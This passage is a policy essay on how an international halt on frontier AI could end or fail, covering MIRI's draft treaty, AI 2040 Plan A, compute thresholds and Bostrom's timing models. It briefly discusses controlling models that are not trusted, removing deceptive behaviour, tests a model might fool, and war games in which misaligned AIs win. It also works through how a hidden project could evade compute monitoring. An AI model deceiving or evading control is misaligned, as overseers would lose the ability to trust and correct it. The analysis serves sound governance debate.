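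Inspectors can enforce a halt by counting chips and measuring power use to establish that nobody is carrying out a large training run. This doesn't require them to learn how anyone's best model works. But to approve further development, they have to judge whether a particular model is safe, which they can hardly do without seeing how the developer trained it. Carlsmith worries that countries would have to share algorithms and other valuable secrets to make such approvals work. An American company might have to show its methods to Chinese inspectors, who would still know them even if they rejected its application. This would matter less if poor security had already let China steal them.

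Approvals also favor some developers over others, because each one goes to a named developer, whereas a halt applies to everyone, at least on paper. If inspectors approved an American model and rejected a Chinese one, they would change who led the AI race, and the Chinese government would suspect that they had intended to.

MIRI's draft already includes a small approval system for medium-sized training runs. The secrets involved at that scale are probably not worth much, because the models are far behind the frontier. The same procedure would be much harder to accept for a model that was ahead of all others.

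Carlsmith also worries that arrangements like this would concentrate power, since a body that can approve the most advanced AI can decide who gets to have it. Governments could start with a red light and design the rest later, but he warns that they might need the rest quite quickly if they couldn't maintain a fully effective halt for long.

### The argument over MIRI's exit plan

After MIRI published its draft in November 2025, people who wanted a full shutdown argued online with people who preferred "Plan A", an internationally controlled, gradual build-up of AI. Both sides wanted an agreement between the United States and China but disagreed about what should happen once it was in place.

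A supporter of Plan A complained mainly that MIRI had no good exit plan and that its restrictions on research would slow down the work that could end the halt. Besides time, alignment researchers need money, talent, computing power, and more capable models to experiment on and use as assistants. He agreed that the world *might* have to stop for decades, but not that it would. If the problem turned out to be solvable sooner, a halt that had held back alignment research would have wasted years.

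A supporter of a shutdown replied that MIRI's draft had as much of an exit plan as Plan A did, because it would create a governing body that could judge credible safety cases when someone produced them. The supporter argued that writing more specific conditions now would be guesswork and that people would know more later. Another participant thought researchers who needed more computing power could ask the body for it.

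The supporter of Plan A then asked whether a body that approved AI development would be running Plan A. It largely would. The two sides still disagreed about when approvals should start and how much evidence the first ones should require. The Plan A supporter thought a developer could justify a further step by showing that it could control a model it did not fully trust, which is the second kind of safety case above. But many shutdown supporters expect a model that can do the hard parts of alignment research to be too dangerous to control.

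The shutdown side is right that nobody can write the final test for ending a halt today. But "a governing body will judge" leaves open how that body could approve an end to the halt and where its evidence would come from, both of which the drafters could settle now. Approval is difficult to get when either of two governments can block it, and so is the evidence if researchers are not allowed to study models like the ones they want to build.

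Plan A has the opposite weakness, because it requires many approvals. If a regulator approved ten steps and had a 2% chance each time of missing a fatal problem, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A shutdown with a single restart would involve only one decision but a much larger jump in capability, so the chance of a fatal mistake in that decision might well exceed 2%. Which approach is riskier depends on how much regulators would learn from each small step.

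The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, worked out a detailed version the following summer in *AI 2040 Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their computing power and temporarily stop all new training. After long negotiations, they resume training under "Total Research Transparency", under which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models but keep the weights private.

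This directly answers Carlsmith's worry about sharing secrets, since companies would have no secret algorithms left to protect. It would also give those algorithms to anyone running a hidden project. Each country would regulate its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, so the plan would not need a world regulator to grant approvals. If one government disliked what it saw in the other's research, the two would talk and perhaps agree to ban that research. In that respect, the burden falls on the government that objects, whereas MIRI's draft puts it on the one that wants to proceed.

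Critics soon made the same complaint about Plan A that its supporters had made about MIRI's draft. The first objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the deal has "no actual decision procedures". Some shutdown supporters added that "don't train new AI until there is a very strong consensus" is a far simpler rule to follow than a long series of fine judgements about safety.

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a shutdown, which it calls "Plan S", mainly because it doubts that a shutdown would hold. But in passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks that the deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would add little to safety or would do more harm than good. In the version of Plan S it likes best, governments stop first, spend several years planning, and then resume. This is close to what Scher and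 colleagues propose, but with a shorter expected wait.

### Making people smarter as a way out

Some halt advocates hope to use the halt to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced researchers can solve alignment. The usual ideas include selecting or editing embryos, connecting brains to computers, and "uploading", or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. In the 2025 exchange, a shutdown supporter described MIRI's plan as building superintelligence eventually, after a lot of enhancement. The supporter of Plan A was sympathetic, and saw enhancement as a fallback if AI could not safely do alignment research.

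Human enhancement is attractive because an enhanced person who grew up among other people would probably have human values, which researchers don't know how to give an AI. The main drawback is time. Even if scientists had a safe method for embryos on the first day of a halt, the first children wouldn't be old enough to finish a doctorate until about 27 years later. Nobody has such a method, and testing one responsibly would take years more. Enhancement therefore suits a halt lasting decades and would be no use in a five-year one.

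Uploads might arrive sooner or much later, and the treaty might forbid some of them. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include an uploaded human. An upload that thought much faster than its inspectors might count as a superintelligence, in which case the treaty would forbid one of the ways of ending the treaty itself.

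Enhancement would also produce better researchers without establishing when the halt could end. Suppose a few hundred exceptionally intelligent people announced in 2060 that they had solved alignment. Officials of ordinary intelligence would have to decide whether to believe them, and might not be able to follow the proof. MIRI's list of possible conditions for lifting the halt doesn't mention enhancement, perhaps because the solution is what matters, whoever finds it.

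### Three test cases

Suppose the major powers stop large training runs for five years, and at the end alignment researchers are no closer to a solution. Under a fixed-length stop, which is what the six-month letter proposed in practice, developers would be free to resume immediately. Under Finke's scheme, one government could bring about much the same result by refusing both the proposed conditions and the two-year extension. Under MIRI's draft, PauseAI's treaty or the superintelligence statement, the halt would remain in force.

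The second group handles this case better, since five wasted years don't make AI any safer. A deadline forces governments to review what they have achieved, whereas a halt that continues by default could last for decades with nobody responsible for the research. But Finke warns that companies that expect a halt to expire would spend it preparing to race, and would lobby hardest just before the deadline. A compulsory review every five years, with the halt continuing unless governments voted to lift it, would keep most of the benefit of a deadline without the automatic restart.

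Eight years into a halt, researchers find a technique that removes deceptive behaviour from every model they are allowed to train. On an international panel of 50 experts, 30 think it will work on much more capable models, 12 think it will fail, and 8 are unsure.

Sixty per cent is not a broad consensus, so the prohibition in the 2025 statement would stay. PauseAI's treaty would also keep the pause, because nobody could call the method guaranteed. No panel binds MIRI's Council, so it could end or continue the halt, but the halt would continue if either government sided with the 12. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the outcome would depend on which of its two burdens of proof applied and on what happened when the institutes disagreed. A company applying its own threshold could side with the 30 and carry on.

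The strict conditions reach a deadlock here, because the experts disagree about larger models and the halt prevents anyone from building one. The best way to resolve this would be a single supervised experiment. The treaty's technical staff could license one run at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, in a secure facility, and both camps would write down their predictions beforehand. If the method failed, the 30 would have to reconsider. If it worked, some sceptics would say, perhaps rightly, that the real problems start at a still higher level, but the panel would know more than before. MIRI's draft permits such an exemption as long as neither government vetoes it. Supporters of the halt have to accept that this is a small step towards Plan A, and that an experiment with a sufficiently capable model could go wrong.

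After more experiments, 47 of the 50 experts say developers can build superintelligence safely, but in many countries about two-thirds of people say they don't want it built.

Only the 2025 statement would clearly keep the prohibition in place in this case. The United States and China could lift MIRI's halt without asking anyone else. PauseAI would require democratic control over the finished system, which is different from asking people whether they want one, though it is hard to imagine a democratic institution ignoring a majority that large for long. The conditional treaty and the companies' thresholds are based on risk and give the public no say.

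The panel was asked whether superintelligence would be safe, but many people would be objecting to something else, such as losing their work or living under whoever owned the machines. The experts could fairly complain that people were refusing cures for diseases because of a fear that the evidence no longer supported, but more alignment research would not address these other objections. Governments would have to offer a share of the wealth and some control over how the systems were used, then ask the public again. If the public in one country agreed and the public in another did not, the statement does not indicate whether the first country could go ahead.

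## How long a halt could last before it fails

An exit test is only useful if the halt lasts until somebody passes it. Many people who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence doubt that it would last that long. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Its two main reasons are that treaties break down and that inspectors can't find every secret project. Better algorithms make the second problem worse every year.

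### How fast the limits wear out

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no monitoring below 10²², a hundredth of that. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take less than 10²² after

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

From then on, anyone could train such a model without asking permission. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

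| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| 1.8 times | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |

The 1.8 is the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues found, the 10 is Ho's newer guess, and the 1.3 is a hypothetical case in which governments suppress most research. The gap between the two limits would last thirty years only if efficiency grew by less than 17% a year.

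These figures describe models at today's 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which are not the ones people fear. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP with current methods (nobody knows the real number). If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in 8.4 years and to 10²² in 12.6. The trend can't continue forever, because after thirty years a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only about five billion, fewer than a phone performs in a second. Algorithms must stop improving before then, but a government can't plan around that limit because nobody knows how low the requirement can go.

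Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, the limit on unmonitored training would have to fall to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in 43 minutes. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years, and would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore restrict research so that the limits could stay where they are.

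Carlsmith doubts that this would work for long, because any chips outside the agreement's control become more powerful as long as inspectors fail to stop the research. Halt advocates can reply that researchers need chips for their experiments, so a shortage of computing power would slow the research even if nobody policed their ideas. One participant in the debate over Plan A guesses that severe limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Efficiency growth would have to fall from about 200% a year now to between 17% and 36% to keep MIRI's two limits apart for that long.

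### What sixteen chips could do

The draft also leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. A patient cheat could use one for a much larger run than the rules permit. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and training might use half of that:

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

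No inspector would be watching the chips. The two-year estimate assumes good engineering, no breakdowns and 8-bit arithmetic throughout. With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and the job takes four years. If the cheat also gets only 30% of the chips' peak speed, it takes six to seven years.

Several clusters working together would be faster, though slow connections between them would waste some of the gain. Waiting for better algorithms would help more. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, matching it after 5.7 years would take only 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheat who then started a two-year run on sixteen chips would have the equivalent of Grok 4 less than eight years into the halt. That is slow, and Grok 4 hasn't caused a catastrophe, but the same method would work for more dangerous models later, and thousands of organisations could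 afford the chips (around $500,000) and electricity.

The calculation is most worrying if the cheat can use methods that others discover. If the research ban works, he has to find the improvements himself, using the same sixteen chips for experiments and training. The ban can therefore be useful even if some researchers keep working, as long as it stops them from building on one another's work.

### Secret projects run by governments

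A government could hide far more than sixteen chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records, power use and similar clues. It calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the Plan A scenario, reports both figures in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

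A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100s, 1.5% would be 75,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in under three months. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

"More than a decade" is also an estimate for Plan A, and it may not apply to a halt. During a halt, a secret project could eventually take the lead even if it progressed slowly, whereas under Plan A it would have to progress faster than developers who keep improving. But a secret project under Plan A could also use the algorithms that companies publish. Which effect is larger depends on how much a secret project could discover alone.

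AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors with digital monitoring and on-site staff could make an unapproved run about as hard to miss as a plane taking off in front of air-traffic control. This is plausible for sites that inspectors know about. The remaining risk comes from unknown sites, which spies and whistleblowers would have to find.

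### Whether governments would keep their word

A government could end a halt by openly leaving the agreement, without running a secret project. Alexander's examples are the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

These examples are less discouraging than they look. Three decades matches the minimum Yudkowsky suggested for alignment. The last START treaty also expired in 2026 by its own terms, which allowed only one extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a 25-year term, its members made it indefinite in 1995, and nearly every country still belongs. Unlimited duration would keep MIRI's halt from expiring as START did, but an American president could still withdraw, which is how the Iran deal failed, or members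 could cheat on a large scale. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

Governments would be far more tempted to develop AI than they were to clone humans. Some halt advocates cite human cloning as proof that the world can refuse a technology for decades, but that restraint was easy because a cloned person gives a country no military advantage.

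One of Plan A's authors estimates, with great uncertainty, a 35–40% chance that an international slowdown or pause agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within five years. If the risk stayed constant, it would be about 9% a year, and the agreement would have only about a 6% chance of lasting thirty years intact. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below 2.3%. Constant risk is a crude assumption. Habits and institutions might make an agreement safer once it had survived its first few years. But over thirty years it would also have to survive at least seven American presidential elections, and a successful halt would prevent the kind of frightening incidents that made people want it, so voters in 2050 might see only an expensive inspectorate and no sign of the danger it was meant to prevent.

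Supporters of Plan A also say that agreements of this kind often broke down in their war games. How strong this evidence is depends on how many games ended that way, what the rules were and who wrote them. One player has described two of the AI Futures Project's exercises, in which people play governments, AI companies and the AI itself. The AI's player draws its goals from a mixture of aligned and misaligned ones. In the first game, a competent American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China led the effort instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and even Brazil wouldn't support its proposal. It also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

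Two games are very little evidence, and these mostly tested whether governments could reach an agreement in time. The results suggest that a halt needs the leading country's support, but they are almost no help in judging whether a halt would still hold after twenty years.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger set, 43 games of an exercise called Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran over four years. It reports that races between developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of nations. These lessons support trying for an agreement, but they don't measure how long one would last. Players can find a move that nobody had considered, but the games can't give a reliable probability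 of collapse because their designers decide how easy it is to cheat.

### What a collapse would leave behind

If a halt failed, developers would restart in a hurry. They would no longer trust their rivals, and they would have all the chips that had accumulated during the halt. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without an agreement.

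He was describing a danger of his own plan, under which countries keep building data centres. To reduce it, the plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them, and use chips that stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, objects that detecting a violation might take days. By then, AIs might have improved themselves enormously, or the violator might have copied the weights and algorithms somewhere safe.

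Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a halt than under Plan A, so less hardware would be left when it ended. Development would also restart from much weaker models than under Plan A, whose models would have reached the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. Governments would therefore have somewhat longer to react, but they would have learned less in the meantime because nobody could have used expert-level models for research.

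The AI Futures Project would rather get some alignment research out of capable AI before an agreement fails. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this. He predicts that humans and AIs working together on alignment "are likely to converge on wrong answers", and that people would push ahead when they should back off (comments reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). He still thinks Plan A might do some good by producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

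Plan A also lets its pause at expert level continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The pause would then have to survive the same elections and secret projects as MIRI's halt, with far more capable models in use. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts his plan.

A halt that eventually fails may still be better than no halt. The person who gave the 35–40% estimate thinks that even a shutdown that dissolved after three years would leave the world better off than an uninterrupted race, because it would have gained time. The risk of collapse is therefore a better reason to use the time well than to refuse to halt.

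### What the waiting costs

Every year of delay also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

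His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The enormous gain in lifespan does nearly all the work here. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

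A halt advocate will object that nobody is choosing between now and never. Bostrom's second model lets safety improve with time. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying of other causes, at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would no longer save more expected life than those deaths cost. The table applies these assumptions to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone today:

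| How much the remaining risk falls each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, as Bostrom also found, because rapid improvement makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow improvement means waiting achieves little. In most of his cases, the best delay is under ten years. Under these assumptions, a thirty-year delay is best only if the risk starts at about 99% and falls by only 2% a year, and launching then would still carry a 54% chance of killing everyone.

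That last result gives some reason to distrust the model, which adds up the expected life of people alive today and gives no weight to anyone born later. For someone who cares about future generations, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay. Bostrom deliberately left that perspective out, and notes that his 2003 work showed how it could make very long delays the best choice. In a note accompanying the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

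Some of his refinements favour longer waits. People who care less about the distant future, or who don't value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, should accept less risk. So should anyone who expects ordinary medicine to improve. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would at today's rate. MIRI's draft would allow specialised medical AI, so medical progress during a halt could reduce the deaths caused by waiting.

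Bostrom also considers when to pause. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply for weeks or months once researchers have a system capable of human-level work to study, then continues more slowly for about a year before the gains fade. Under many of his settings, the best plan is to build that system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, which amounts to a conditional pause. This requires tests that the system can't fool, and it requires building a system that MIRI thinks nobody could safely control even before deployment.

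Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should want an earlier launch, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. The two disagree mainly about whether safety work would be fast enough and whether anyone would really pause before full deployment.

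A halt would probably do less economic harm than medical harm, at least at first. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the economy over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. Companies have barely begun to use the AI they have. After that, the loss would grow every year.

The political risks also grow over time. Carlsmith worries about the concentration of power and about losing ground to authoritarian governments. A body that controls chips and research for thirty years will acquire budgets, allies and reasons to continue, and if algorithms keep improving, it will have to watch more people each year. Alexander argues that the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics build up during a halt and will eventually outweigh the remaining danger from AI, which he expects to take decades, not centuries.

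Critics also fear that a halt might never end, but it can't be likely both to last forever and to collapse soon. Most measures that reduce one risk increase the other. For example, destroying the chip factories would make a halt harder to break but also harder to end.

### Which objections also apply to a short pause

Most of these problems depend on length, as a rough comparison shows:

| | Six months | Five years | Thirty years |
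|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the compute needed for a given capability, at threefold growth | 1.7 times | 243 times | Too large to be credible |
| Chance the agreement breaks down or weakens badly, at 9% a year | 5% | 35–40% | About 94% |
| Deaths from all causes, at 170,000 a day | 31 million | 310 million | 1.9 billion |

The last row shows the largest number of deaths that a delay could fail to prevent. It assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived on the first day of the delay and prevented every death, and that the population and death rate stay the same.

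A six-month pause is short enough that its limits would hardly erode, a secret project would have little time, and no permanent inspectorate would be needed. As with a long halt, developers who stay outside can still catch up and the restart can still be rushed, although far less unused capacity would have built up. A short pause is also easier to waste, because one that starts three years too soon would end before the danger arrives, while a long halt could still be in force. Pausing too early might also leave people less willing to stop again when it matters, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.
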